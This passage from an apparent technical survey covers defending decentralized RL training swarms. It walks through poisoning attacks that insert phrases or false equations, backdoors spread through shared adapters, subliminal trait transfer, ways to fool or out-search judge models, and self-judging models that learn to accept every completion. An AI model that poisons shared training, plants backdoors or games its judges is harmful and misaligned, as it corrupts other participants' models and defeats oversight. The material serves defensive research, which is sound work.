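Some participants won't want to reveal their weights, because they sell access to the model or trained it on private data. They could still publish a hash of the weights, but a verifier couldn't download the weights and rerun the completion.

One way around this is a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The processor signs a statement, called an *attestation*, identifying the program it has loaded. A participant could let an attested program load the weights, compare them with the published hash, generate the completion and sign the result. The receivers would check the signature without seeing the weights.

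EigenAI's verifiers use such hardware to keep customers' prompts and outputs secret when they rerun a disputed request. Several parties each hold part of the decryption key and release it only if the attestation shows that the hardware is running the approved program. Participants in a swarm could encrypt their weights in the same way.

The guarantee depends on the hardware. Alves and colleagues assume that the attestation is reliable and that fewer key holders collude than are needed to reconstruct the key. They also list attackers who try to infer private data from the program's timing or other side effects. Everyone must also trust the manufacturer, which a swarm of strangers may not accept.

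### Proofs without the weights

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it, and it relies on mathematics rather than trusted hardware. Here, the participant would prove that they know weights that match the commitment and that these weights produce the answer from the prompt. To do this, they turn the model's calculation into a very large set of equations and show that the equations have a solution.

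The difficulty is how long the proofs take. Ong and colleagues estimate that, with a separate proof for every token, zkLLM would take about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model, and another 18 to check the proofs. Lim and Yong found with a different system that proving time depends mostly on the model's weights. Doubling the maximum text length from 8 to 16 tokens increased the proving time for TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, only from 94.8 to 99.0 seconds. A single proof for a whole answer could therefore be much faster than the estimate suggests, though they didn't test long answers.

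The method saves further time by proving only part of the calculation. The participant divides the model's computation into chunks, roughly two per layer, and commits to the activations at every chunk boundary. A random draw selects some of the chunks, and the participant proves that each one turns its committed input into its committed output. The participant also always proves the first and last chunks, which connect the computation to the prompt and the answer.

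Lim and Yong ran this once on Llama-2-70B, using a computer with 2 TB of memory and a maximum text length of eight tokens. They proved five of the 163 chunks.

| Stage | Time | When it is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Loading and converting the weights | 2.5 hours | Once per version of the model |
| Committing to the weights | 2.9 hours | Once per version of the model |
| Running the model | 13.5 hours | For every answer |
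| Committing to the boundaries and proving five chunks | 21 minutes | For every answer |
| Checking the proof | 46 seconds | For every answer |

The proof is 4.34 MiB, and the verifier doesn't need the weights. But if exactly one of the 161 other chunks is false, the three random checks have only a 3/161 (1.9%) chance of finding it. Raising that chance to 95% would take 160 independent audits. Even if every answer faced such an audit, the penalty would have to be about 54 times the gain to deter cheating.

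The first two rows are especially a problem for training, because the weights change every round. Preparing each new version of Llama-2-70B would take 5.4 hours. For TinyLlama, preparation took about six minutes, and proving all 47 chunks of one short answer took another 21. When the proof covered the first chunk, the last chunk and two random ones, combining twelve requests in one proof reduced the time per request from 99 to about 15 seconds. But all twelve requests then depend on the same random draw, so they aren't twelve independent audits.

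The system proves an integer version of the model, which differs noticeably from the original. On 334,705 positions in a text collection, the two versions of TinyLlama agreed on the most probable token about 85% of the time. They diverged by 0.118 nats per token, close to the 0.11 between the Qwen models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, although the Qwen estimate comes from text written by one of the models. A participant who generates with the original and proves the integer version would be declaring the wrong model.

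The whole-number version also selects the most probable token every time. GRPO needs a group of different completions, so participants couldn't use the system for training until it could also prove random sampling.

Lim and Yong don't claim that the proofs keep the weights secret. They add nothing to mask the data, so a proof may reveal something about the weights. Most of the timings come from single runs with test parameters that would not be secure in real use. Both researchers work at TrueOpen, a company that plans to use the protocol in its own network.

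One of their findings also affects audits that don't use proofs. They prepared the same model ten times, and the short fingerprints they recorded of its weights and settings were identical each time. After each preparation, they ran the model on a GPU three times with the same input and compared the second and third outputs with the first. Four of the 20 comparisons did not match token for token, which they attribute to the order of calculations on the chip. A verifier who had exactly the right weights but required identical text would have rejected those four honest repetitions. Even with declared weights, audits therefore still need a tolerance or reproducible arithmetic.

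### Corrupted weights reproduce their outputs

Suppose Dana wants other models to write "All hail to the thief". She trains her own model on solutions that contain the phrase until it appears in every answer. She publishes the model's hash, samples completions from the model and submits them with the correct seeds. She has followed the protocol, so she passes every audit that uses her weights. Every token has an acceptable rank, the activations match and an exact rerun gives the same bytes.

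When all participants must run the same model, their hashes have to match, so a different hash exposes a malicious participant. This check fails once participants may run different models, because there is no correct hash to compare theirs with.

Dana needs no unusual skill to make such a model, because Blagoev and colleagues' honest models learned the phrase just by training on poisoned completions.

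Secret weights make this harder to notice. Lim and Yong mention the Hollow-LLM attack, in which a participant chooses private weights that satisfy a model's equations with almost no real computation. The resulting proof is valid, but it doesn't show that the weights belong to a useful language model.

A stricter system could also audit the training. Verde can settle disputes about training steps, so a participant could publish its starting weights and training data and let others check that they produce the declared weights. This would show that the participant ran the stated training program but not that the data were harmless, and in SAPO every participant chooses which completions to train on.

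Declared weights restrict an attacker. Dana can no longer write a completion by hand or alter one afterwards, unless she first trains a model to produce it. A verifier can also compute how probable a completion was under her model, which is the missing q(x) in the likelihood ratio. If the model is corrupted, however, this probability only shows that the poisoned text is normal for that model. More usefully, the verifier can run its own prompts on its copy of the model.

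### CHORUS: examining the model itself

Biswas and colleagues developed CHORUS for participants who exchange adapters instead of completions. Each participant trains an adapter for the same base model, sends it to its neighbours and averages its own adapter with those it accepts. An attacker can spread a *backdoor* through a shared adapter, which is a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. In their experiments, the trigger was the word "BadMagic", and the backdoored model refused any request that contained it.

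CHORUS applies two tests to every adapter and rejects it if either test fails.

The first test relies on backdoored models copying refusals easily. The receiver shows the adapter three example questions with answers, one of which pairs a rare word with a refusal, and then asks a new question containing the same word. It repeats this with 30 prompts and votes to reject the adapter if it refuses more than 25% of the time. The neighbours who received the adapter decide by majority vote. The receiver doesn't need to know the attacker's trigger. In one run, even the word "the" made a backdoored adapter refuse 60% of the time, compared with 6.7% for a clean one.

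The second test looks for a memorised refusal. The receivers give the adapter prompts without any example of a refusal and collect phrases that recur in its answers. For each phrase y, they measure how much more probable it becomes when the prompt contains it as an example:

$$\Delta(\theta, y) = \text{average of } \big[\ell_\theta(y \mid \text{with example}) - \ell_\theta(y \mid \text{without example})\big]$$

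Here ℓ is the log-probability per token under adapter θ. Seeing the phrase makes a model much more likely to write it, unless the model has already memorised it, in which case the probability hardly changes. The receiver divides the sender's value by its own and rejects the adapter if the ratio is below 0.1 for any phrase. For one refusal, the receivers' value was about 1.07 and the attacker's was −0.08, which gives a ratio of −0.07.

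The main experiments ran for 24 rounds with 16 participants, one of them malicious, and each participant had three neighbours. The following figures are averages over three runs. The attack success rate is the share of prompts containing the trigger that the attacker's neighbours refused in the last three rounds.

| Model and training data | Success without defence | Success with CHORUS | Success if the attacker is known | Honest adapters rejected |
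|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | 48.2% | 1.9% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Dolly-15k | 53.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, Alpaca | 62.6% | 2.2% | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, Dolly-15k | 60.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.7% |

CHORUS rejected every one of the attacker's adapters in all these runs. AlignIns, an older method that looks for adapters whose numbers deviate from those of the others, missed between 3% and 25% of the attacker's adapters and rejected more than a third of the honest ones. Its mistakes resemble those of a likelihood check because it treats unusual adapters as suspicious.

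In the Llama and Alpaca setting, the first test alone missed about 10% of the attacker's adapters and the second about 8%, but the two missed different adapters. The first test weakens as the attacker keeps training, because the memorised refusal depends less and less on examples. The second needs several rounds to collect enough phrases.

Biswas and colleagues also tested an attacker who trained to pass the first test. By round 15, all three neighbours scored this attacker's adapter below the limit, but the second test still detected it. This was a single run, and the attacker didn't train against the second test. The tests add only 404 bytes to each exchange but make each round take three to four times as long.

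These results depend on most of each participant's neighbours being honest, because attackers could otherwise win the vote. All participants must also share a base model and tokenizer, because the receiver uses its own adapter as the standard for comparison. CHORUS therefore covers only the mildest differences between models, and would need further changes to help a Qwen model examine a Llama model.

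The experiments also covered only refusals. The first test counts answers that contain one of 18 typical refusal phrases, such as "I cannot", so it would miss a false equation or an overlong solution. The second test might detect "All hail to the thief", since the phrase would keep recurring in the answers, but nobody has tested this. Detection would also have to happen early, because the receiver ignores phrases that its own adapter is already likely to produce, and after 40 rounds of poisoned training this phrase could be one of them.

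## Can an output be judged without knowing which model produced it?

Dana's completions pass every audit of her declared weights, but anyone who reads them can see that "All hail to the thief" doesn't belong in a maths solution. A receiver can therefore judge a completion by its content, without knowing which model produced it. A fixed rule can check the result, and a separate language model, called a *judge model*, can read the rest. Neither check requires the generator's weights or token probabilities, so participants can run any models they like.

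### Checks on the result

GRPO's verifiable rewards already check results in this way. How much they cover depends on the rule.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | The final answer matches the known one | Everything in the reasoning |
| Unit tests | The program gives the right output for the tested inputs | Unneeded imports, side effects, errors on other inputs |
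| Formal proof | The theorem follows from the axioms by valid steps | Irrelevant comments, needless length, a theorem that doesn't express the intended problem |

Formal proofs allow the strictest check. The participant writes the proof in a language such as Lean, and a program tests every step against the rules of logic, rejecting any proof that uses a false equation as a step. But the program ignores comments, so an irrelevant phrase could still appear there. Somebody must also first state the problem formally, which is rarely worth the effort for a school word problem.

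All four kinds of poisoned completion satisfy the rules used by Blagoev and colleagues, who note that the choice of reward determines which attacks are possible. A stricter rule could stop some attacks without a language model, for example by allowing programs to use only certain libraries or by recalculating every equation in a solution. But recalculation would miss an equation written in words, such as a sentence saying that two cows and two pigs make five animals.

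Failing an outcome check is also poor evidence of malice, because a model that is still learning gets many answers wrong. Attackers who know the correct answers almost always pass. Suppose that 250 of 1,000 completions are malicious, all 250 are correct, and honest participants solve 40% of the problems. Then 300 honest completions pass, and 45% of the passing completions are malicious, compared with 25% of all completions. If honest participants solve only 10% of the problems, 77% of the passing completions are malicious.

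An attacker can also use wrong answers. In the false-equation experiment, the malicious participant supplied completions in groups of 12. If all 12 had been correct, each would have had an advantage of zero, so the participant supplied six poisoned completions with correct answers and six completions with wrong answers. This gave each poisoned completion an advantage of 1.

The rule sometimes stops honest models from passing on what they have learned. One poisoned model counted 5 rides on a luge instead of 4, which made its final answer wrong. Another wrote that 2 × 2 = 5 monsters appeared on the second day, but then doubled 4 to get the number for the third day. Its total of 62 was correct, so an exact-answer check would reward the false equation along with the rest of the solution.

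### How the judge defence works

For heterogeneous swarms, Blagoev and colleagues propose that each receiver run a judge model on every incoming completion.

1. The receiver tells the judge that the solution may be malicious. It asks the judge to examine every sentence and every step for faulty logic, wrong calculations, needless length and irrelevant or malicious content.
2. The judge summarises its criticism and then answers "yes" or "no". It has to answer "no" if any sentence or step is unacceptable, or if it has any significant criticism.
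3. The receiver multiplies the verifiable reward by the decision, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0:

$$r_i = r_{\text{verifiable}} \times r_{\text{judge}}$$

A completion therefore earns a reward only if its answer is correct and the judge accepts it. A rejected completion stays in its group with a reward of zero, which affects training differently from discarding it.

Suppose a group for the ticket problem contains one poisoned correct completion, one honest correct completion and two wrong ones. Without a judge, both correct completions have an advantage of 1. If the judge rejects the poisoned one, its advantage falls to −0.58 and the honest one's rises to 1.73. The model then learns to avoid the poisoned text as well as to prefer the honest solution. But if the judge accepts the poisoned completion and rejects the honest one, the two advantages are swapped, and the update trains the model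 to produce the poisoned text and avoid a correct solution.

Researchers often have judge models rank answers, but Blagoev and colleagues had theirs answer yes or no because models write mostly gibberish early in training. With ranking, a fluent poisoned completion would place above most of the honest ones and receive a high reward. A yes-or-no judge can reject every completion.

The judge samples its text from the 10 most probable tokens at each position, so the same completion may pass on one run and fail on the next. Always choosing the most probable token worked very poorly, and sampling from more than 10 let too many poisoned completions pass by chance.

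### Results in the first version

The November 2025 version used the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. It blocked 91.7% of completions with the inserted phrase and 95.2% of those with the false equation. The logit check had done slightly better on the phrase but far worse on the equation, which a judge can classify as wrong even when its tokens are probable.

These figures cover only poisoned completions. Blagoev and colleagues say that the judge made learning less efficient, which suggests that it also rejected useful honest work. The judge did not work on programming tasks because code was too difficult to assess, according to their blog summary.

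### Results in the later version

In the later version, published in the *Findings of ACL 2026*, Blagoev and colleagues used Qwen2.5-14B as the judge and measured how many completions of each kind it accepted.

| Kind of completion | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted phrase | 3.75% | 96.25% |
| False equation | 1.54% | 98.46% |
| Honest | 74.75% | 25.25% |

This judge missed fewer than half as many poisoned completions as the Llama judge. Its size may explain the difference, but it also belongs to a different model family, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of size.

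In training, the defence stopped the irrelevant-phrase, false-equation and library-import attacks. Blagoev and colleagues report that only the excessive-length attack got past it, because those completions are correct but unnecessarily long.

A judge that lets some poison through can still protect training, because the attack needs a certain amount of it to succeed. In one test without a defence, a single poisoned completion in every group of 12 had very little success, while three or six succeeded every time within 20 iterations. If an attacker submits three per group and each has a 3.75% chance of acceptance, an average of about 0.11 per group get through, or one in every nine groups, which is far below the one per group that had very little success in the test. This estimate assumes that the judge's errors are independent, and an attacker who found a wording that the judge usually accepts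 would get many more through.

### What the judge costs honest participants

The 14B judge rejects about a quarter of honest completions. Suppose 2,500 of 10,000 completions are poisoned with the inserted phrase. The judge rejects about 2,406 of those and about 1,894 of the 7,500 honest ones, so about 44% of the completions it rejects are honest.

By Bayes' rule, a rejection by the judge multiplies the odds that a completion is malicious by 0.9625 / 0.2525, or about 3.8, and an acceptance divides them by about 20. An acceptance is therefore much stronger evidence that a completion is not malicious than a rejection is that it is.

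| Share with the inserted phrase | Chance that a rejected completion is malicious | Chance that an accepted completion is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.005% |
| 5% | 17% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 56% | 1.6% |

A receiver who only wants clean training data may find this acceptable. If 5% of completions are malicious, rejection is worthwhile when accepting a malicious completion does more than about five times as much harm as losing an honest one. But a system that fined or expelled participants for each rejection would mostly punish honest ones.

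The honest sample consisted of solutions from the dataset, so the 25.25% figure may not apply to completions from models in training. These models write clumsier text, especially early on, and the judge may reject more of it. But many of those completions have wrong answers and would get no reward anyway.

The strict instructions may explain many of the false rejections. One objection is enough for a "no", so the risk of a false rejection grows with the number of sentences, much as it does with the number of tokens in the logit check. If a judge wrongly objected to one sentence in 20, and its mistakes were independent, it would reject about 26% of correct six-sentence solutions.

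This loss, like other false rejections, matters most on hard problems. If models solve a problem 2% of the time, the 14B judge would reduce the share of groups of 12 completions that contain a rewarded answer from about 22% to 17%.

On easy problems, the judge can cause updates that wouldn't otherwise happen. Four correct completions normally all have an advantage of zero. If the judge rejects one, its advantage becomes −1.73 and the others' become 0.58, so the model learns to write in a way the judge accepts. This helps if the rejected solution has a real flaw. A random rejection only adds noise, and if the judge rejects a harmless style, all participants gradually lose that style.

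### Why a model in training can't be its own judge

Running a second model takes memory and time, so Blagoev and colleagues also used the models in training to judge incoming completions, but these models soon accepted every completion.

This follows from the reward. Let v be the verifiable reward of a completion. The model's total reward is v if it answers "yes" and zero if it answers "no". Since v is either 0 or 1, "yes" always earns at least as much as "no", and it earns more whenever the completion is correct. Poisoned completions are correct too, so accepting them earns the same reward as accepting clean ones. The reward doesn't depend on whether a completion is malicious, and a model maximises it by accepting every completion.

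A separate judge doesn't have this problem, because training doesn't change its weights. A model could perhaps learn to judge if it also received labelled examples of malicious completions and lost reward for accepting them, but somebody would have to collect the examples.

Blagoev and colleagues also had the models criticise and rewrite incoming completions before learning from them, but this was too unstable. Some models learned to remove the malicious text, while others repeated it and so learned it anyway.

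A separate judge must already be good at the task. Participants who train 1.5-billion-parameter models on school maths can easily find a 14-billion-parameter judge. Participants who train the best available model for a difficult task may not have a better one to judge its outputs. They may still find a usable judge, because checking a solution is often easier than writing one, but this is less certain for a long program than for a sum.

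### What a judge can miss

The choice of judge matters a lot. On code, the first version failed and the later one stopped the library import. An unfamiliar import is also fairly easy to spot in a program that only needs to multiply two numbers. A harmful change could be much harder to spot in a long program that needs many libraries, but these experiments did not test that.

Excessive length poses a different problem because a long solution may contain no wrong or irrelevant sentences. To assess whether a solution is succinct, as the instructions require, the judge would have to decide how long a good solution should be, and reasonable people disagree about that. A rule that counts tokens can enforce a limit more consistently, as the length reward in INTELLECT-2 does.

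An attacker can also write text that influences the judge, because the judge reads the completion as part of its input. Wording unrelated to the solution may therefore affect the verdict. Blagoev and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but leave such attacks for future work, so their catch rates apply to attackers who did not try to deceive the judge.

Fine-tuning may make judges more reliable. According to *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026), researchers often prefer fine-tuned judges to the strongest general models because they perform better at smaller sizes and are less prone to common biases. The paper mainly examines how long such a judge remains useful. This matters in a swarm because the models that write the completions change every round, while the judge stays the same.

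Small judge models would also reduce the cost of judging. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026) train such models in *PoQ-Judge* for networks in which strangers run language models for paying users. These judges don't need a reference answer, so they could also score answers to open questions, for which no exact-answer rule exists. But a quality score doesn't test for malice, since an overlong or subtly biased answer may still be of high quality.

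### Subliminal learning

A judge can object only to what it can find in the text. Blagoev and colleagues plan to extend their attacks with *subliminal learning*, in which a model acquires a trait from text that seems unrelated to that trait. A malicious participant would submit correct, ordinary-looking solutions that teach the other models bad behaviour on different tasks. Blagoev and colleagues consider this attack "virtually impossible to defend against".

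*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025). The experimenters told a teacher model that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers, then trained a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the owl.

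Cloud and colleagues concluded that this works only if the teacher and the student start from the same base model. If that were always true, a participant with a different model would be safe. Tang, Anand and Paulo tested the condition on small Pythia and OLMo models in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026). They trained students on numbers from a teacher with a favourite animal and compared them with control students, whose numbers came from a model without one. They counted the students that gave the animal a higher probability than any control did.

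| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among these students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia with 160 and 410 million parameters | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

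The increases are in percentage points of probability. Because the medians exclude students that did not beat every control, they overstate the typical effect. Transfer was still far weaker between different models than within one model. But it occurred more often than chance would predict in every row, so transfer does not strictly require a shared base model. In one case, transfer between Pythia models with different initial weights and data order raised the probability by 61 points. Tang and colleagues caution that the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often followed long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

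In one test, a more complex skill did not transfer between model families. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a Qwen model to count letters, then trained students on its answers to a separate set of 11,000 prompts. In one set-up, a student from the same base model reached 59.8% accuracy, a gain of 32.5 points. A student from the Nemotron family reached 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control. Direct training on letter counting raised the Nemotron student to 80.9%, so it was capable of learning the skill.

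*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that subliminal learning happens because the student learns an approximation of the steering vector for the teacher's trait. A *steering vector* is a direction in a model's activation space that strengthens a trait when added to the activations. In tests with ten traits, a vector from a Qwen or OLMo model helped most reliably to predict text that the same model had written. A vector transferred between two OLMo models that differed only in their later training helped in every setting.

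*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) takes a stricter view, treating the teacher as a random network whose numbers have meaning only to a model with the same initial weights. This would explain why shuffling the numbers destroys the effect. It doesn't fit well with the results of Tang and colleagues, who replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often the teacher used each number. With these replacements, 40–92% of the effect remained for Pythia, but only 5–36% for OLMo.

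If the weaker transfer between families also holds for larger models, the same model diversity that prevents origin checks from working offers some protection from subliminal learning. But many participants in a heterogeneous swarm may still use the same base model, as all eight did in the main experiment by Amico and colleagues. An attacker who used that model could influence all of those participants through subliminal learning.

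An attacker can do more with ordinary language than with numbers. In *phantom transfer*, a teacher with a hidden preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, answers everyday instructions, and a filter and a judge model remove answers that refer to the preference. Feng and colleagues report that the preference can still pass to a different model. Later studies attributed this to faint traces in the wording, which people and judge models can often find. A judge may therefore be more likely to detect text that influences many kinds of model than a signal that only one model can pick up. However, the judge in the original filter missed traces even though it had been told which preference to look for, and a receiver in a swarm would not have that information.

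Whether such text does harm also depends on how the receiver trains. Feng and colleagues trained a student on 25,800 number lists from a teacher with a preference for cats. The student named the cat 3% of the time when they updated all its weights, and 87% of the time when they used the smallest possible adapter. They think that restricting the update favours simple changes, such as a preference for one animal. Adapters would make participants' weights easier to audit, but they may also make participants more susceptible to hidden traits.

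More data also strengthened the effect. With 500,000 lists, even a student that updated all its weights clearly acquired the preference. Repeating a small set many times was less effective. In the main experiments of Blagoev and colleagues, the malicious participant submitted 9,600 completions in total, which is close to the size of the smallest set that Feng and colleagues used. With that set, only students with small adapters acquired the preference strongly. The comparison is rough because a maths solution is longer than a list of numbers, and none of the experiments with number lists used GRPO.

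### A common judge that anyone can rerun

Receivers can disagree about a completion if they use different judge models, or if they use the same judge but it samples different words on each run. They can avoid this by agreeing on one judge model, with fixed instructions, settings and seed, and running it with reproducible arithmetic. Everyone then gets the same verdict on the same text, whichever model wrote it. A verifier can check a verdict with only the text and the judge's weights, so nobody has to store the weights of every participant's model.

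A common judge can also save work. If four participants each supply 96 completions and judge those of the other three, they make 1,152 judgements per round. If one party judges every completion and publishes the verdicts, 384 judgements are enough, plus a few reruns to check that party's honesty.

Gensyn has built software for such reruns. *Introducing REE*, by Ortega, Decker and Boneville, says it runs more than 40 open models with identical results on all supported hardware. Each run produces the output and a receipt that links it to the model, the prompt and the settings. Another person can check that nobody has altered the receipt, or repeat the run and compare the output. Ortega and colleagues stress that a receipt is "not a lie detector". It shows which model gave the verdict, but the verdict may still be wrong.

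Gensyn's *Introducing Judge* applies the same idea to evaluation. Several parties run the judge on the same case, and Verde settles any disagreement. Gensyn argues that a commercial model behind a closed interface is unsuitable as a judge because the provider can change it without notice and nobody can repeat an old verdict.

In the demonstration, models from RL Swarm, Gensyn's network for joint training, bet on the answer to a reasoning problem as the evidence appears piece by piece. Correct bets pay more when placed early. At the end, the judge picks the winning answer based on all the evidence. The betting models can differ because the verifiers rerun only the judge. Gensyn lists both Judge and RL Swarm among the applications on its test network.

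This is a working example of reproducible judging with different models, though the description comes from the company and gives no error rate for the verdicts. The judge settles bets and doesn't screen the completions that RL Swarm models train on. Screening them would be harder because some of the text may be an attempt to deceive the judge.

Reproducibility also makes a judge predictable. If the seed is public in advance, an attacker can run the judge on many versions of a poisoned completion and submit one that it accepts. At an acceptance rate of 3.75%, this takes about 27 attempts on average if the verdicts are independent. The participants could instead draw the seed after everyone has submitted, just as auditors should draw their sample after the commitment. The attacker then couldn't predict the exact verdict, but could still search for text that the judge accepts with most seeds.

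## What can be learned by comparing several models or many outputs?

A judge model reads one completion at a time and can miss text that looks reasonable on its own. Without the generator's weights, a receiver can still gather more evidence by scoring a completion under several models, looking for short improbable passages, comparing a participant's recent work with its earlier work, or comparing different participants' answers.

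Researchers developed these four methods for other purposes, such as detecting machine-written text or auditing companies that sell access to models. Blagoev and colleagues tested none of them as defences, and no one is known to have tested them on completions shared in training.

### Scoring a completion under several models

A completion that is improbable under one model may simply have come from another, but it is more unusual for a completion to be improbable under several dissimilar models.

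1. It collects honest completions of similar tasks from many models.
2. Several reference models score these completions in nats per character, so that different tokenizers don't distort the comparison. This gives the usual range of honest scores for each reference model.
3. The same models score each new completion.
4. The receiver treats the completion as suspicious only if its score is unusually low under every one of them.

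A receiver with several models can set a tighter limit on the loss it tolerates. At the gaps given earlier, an honest 700-token answer from a Qwen model loses about 77 nats under another Qwen model and about 205 under a Phi model. A receiver with only the Phi model has to tolerate the larger loss, but one with both can rely on the Qwen score, even if it doesn't know which model the sender runs.

Comparing an output against several reference models works only if they include one fairly closely related to each model that honest participants run. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) estimated the distances between the outputs of 13 models and found that outputs were usually more similar between models of the same family than between models of the same size. Using three Llama models of different sizes as references would therefore add little to using one.

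An honest participant can still fail if it has trained its model to write solutions in Basque or in an unusual notation, because its text may be improbable under every reference model. The rule also helps attackers, who only need a text that is probable under one of the models. Requiring a good average score across the models would make attacks harder, but would reject more honest text from uncommon model families.

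*LLMDet* (2023), a tool for detecting machine-written text, computes a score for each of several models and passes all the scores to a trained classifier. To save time, it looks up the probabilities of short word sequences in a dictionary for each model instead of running the models. A similar classifier might recognise which family of models generated a completion. It would need examples of poisoned completions to recognise malicious ones, and it might still miss a new kind of attack.

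### Correcting for expected surprise

Some positions in a text are harder to predict than others. If 50 words are equally likely to start a sentence, each has a negative log-probability, or *surprise*, of 3.9 nats, and none of them is suspicious. After "4 × 6 =", almost all the probability is on 24, so a surprise of 3.9 nats would be remarkable. A receiver can correct for this by subtracting the entropy H_t of its model's prediction at each position t:

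$$e_t = -\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - H_t$$

The *excess surprise* e_t is zero for each of the 50 words and almost 3.9 for the wrong number.

*Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2024) proves that the average surprise of a long text under the model that generated it approaches the average entropy of that model's predictions. The average excess of surprise over entropy therefore approaches zero for the reference model's own text. For honest text from another model, the gap between the models remains, so the correction removes the effect of an unpredictable subject but not that of a different model.

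### Looking for local spikes

Average log-likelihood can hide a short insertion. In an invented example, a 700-token solution contains a six-token phrase, and each token in the phrase is about 2,400 times less probable (7.8 nats) than the surrounding text. The phrase lowers the total log-likelihood by 46.8 nats, but its effect on the average depends on how much text the receiver averages over.

| Tokens in the average | Extra surprise per token due to the phrase |
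|---|---|
| 700 | 0.067 nats |
| 100 | 0.47 nats |
| 20 | 2.3 nats |
| 6 | 7.8 nats |

The effect is smaller than the gap of about 0.11 nats between two honest Qwen models when averaged over the whole solution, but about 70 times larger than that gap when averaged over the phrase alone. A receiver can therefore compute the average excess for every run of six tokens and check the highest.

A 700-token text has 695 such runs, so even rare false alarms add up, as they do in the logit check. Honest text also contains spikes, for example at a rare name or a switch to another language. It may be more useful to have a judge model examine the text around a spike than to reject the completion because of it.

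The method is poor at finding the other kinds of poisoning. A false equation that adds 3 nats at a single token raises the six-token average by only 0.5 nats, and an overlong solution may have no spike.

An inserted phrase causes no spike once the receiver's own model has learned it, so the receiver should use a copy of a model that is kept out of the training. An attacker could also use earlier text to make the phrase more predictable. Blagoev and colleagues used "Hail to the Thief", the title of a Radiohead album, and an earlier sentence that mentions Radiohead albums would probably make it much less surprising.

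### Cross-perplexity and Binoculars

Another way to estimate the expected surprise is to use a second model. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, do this to distinguish machine-written from human-written text. Their score is

$$B = \frac{-\sum_t \log p(x_t)}{-\sum_t \sum_v r_t(v) \log p_t(v)}$$

Here p and r are the probabilities that two similar models give to the next token, given the text so far, and v runs over all possible tokens. The numerator is the surprise of the actual text under p. The denominator is the expected surprise under p if r had chosen each token. Dividing the denominator by the number of tokens gives the logarithm of the *cross-perplexity*.

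In the earlier example with "So", "Thus" and "Hence", the expected surprise was 1.106 nats when the generator chose the word and the reference model scored it. "Hence" has a surprise of 2.303 nats, so its ratio of actual to expected surprise is 2.08. "Thus" has a surprise of 0.511 nats and a ratio of 0.46. The detector adds up the actual and expected surprise over the whole text before it divides one total by the other.

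Hans and colleagues use two versions of the Falcon model and classify a text as machine-written if B is below 0.901. Their main example is a GPT-4 paragraph about a capybara astrophysicist. Without the prompt, a detector assigns such words a low probability, so a test of surprise alone would attribute the paragraph to a human. But the paragraph's expected surprise is also high, and B is only 0.73. Across a range of documents, the method detected over 90% of machine-written texts while misclassifying 0.01% of human ones. *SPADE* (2026) still uses it as a baseline, with pairs of Falcon, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models.

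In a swarm, the receiver usually knows the prompt, so the capybara problem is less serious. The greater difficulty is that honest and poisoned completions may both be machine-written. The score may help detect gibberish, since random token sequences averaged about 1.35 and human text about 1. Blagoev and colleagues suggest that attackers use random text for the wrong answers they add to a group. But honest models also write gibberish early in training, so gibberish would not be clear evidence of an attack.

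Familiar text can look machine-written no matter who submits it. The US Constitution scored 0.76, and 3 of 11 famous texts fell below the limit, so an attacker might hide a message in a well-known quotation. Hans and colleagues did not test source code or deliberate attempts to fool the detector. The two scoring models must share a tokenizer, but the generator can use a different one. The method works better on longer texts, so it would be less reliable on a six-token passage.

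### Comparing a participant with its earlier self

A *two-sample test* estimates whether two collections of text could come from the same distribution, so it could help detect when a participant suddenly starts to write differently. The version by Gao and colleagues could work in a swarm.

1. The receiver asks a participant to answer a fixed set of prompts several times each, and keeps the answers.
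2. Later, it asks for new answers to the same prompts.
3. For every two answers to the same prompt, it counts the positions at which they have the same character.
4. It computes how much more similar the answers are within each collection than between the two:

$$D = \bar{k}_{\text{early}} + \bar{k}_{\text{recent}} - 2\,\bar{k}_{\text{between}}$$

5. It shuffles the answers between the collections many times and recomputes D. If few shuffles give a value as high as the original one, the change is unlikely to be due to chance.

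Each k̄ is an average number of matching positions, and D estimates a distance called the *Maximum Mean Discrepancy*. Suppose two early answers match at 20 positions on average, two recent answers at 22, and an early and a recent answer at 15. Then D is 20 + 22 − 2 × 15, or 12. If 3 of 1,000 shuffles give a D of 12 or more, the p-value is 0.003.

A phrase at the start of every recent answer should strongly affect this test, because the recent answers all match at the phrase and it shifts the rest of their text out of alignment with the early answers.

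The test by Gao and colleagues detected quantisation and watermarks (hidden statistical signals in the text) with a median probability of 77.4%, using about ten answers to each of 25 prompts and allowing 5% false alarms. They then audited 31 commercial services that offered Llama models, and 11 failed.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports much weaker results for quantised versions of smaller models, which the test detected less than 20% of the time and usually about 5%. Copies of the same model running on different software also sometimes produced quite different text, which could cause false alarms.

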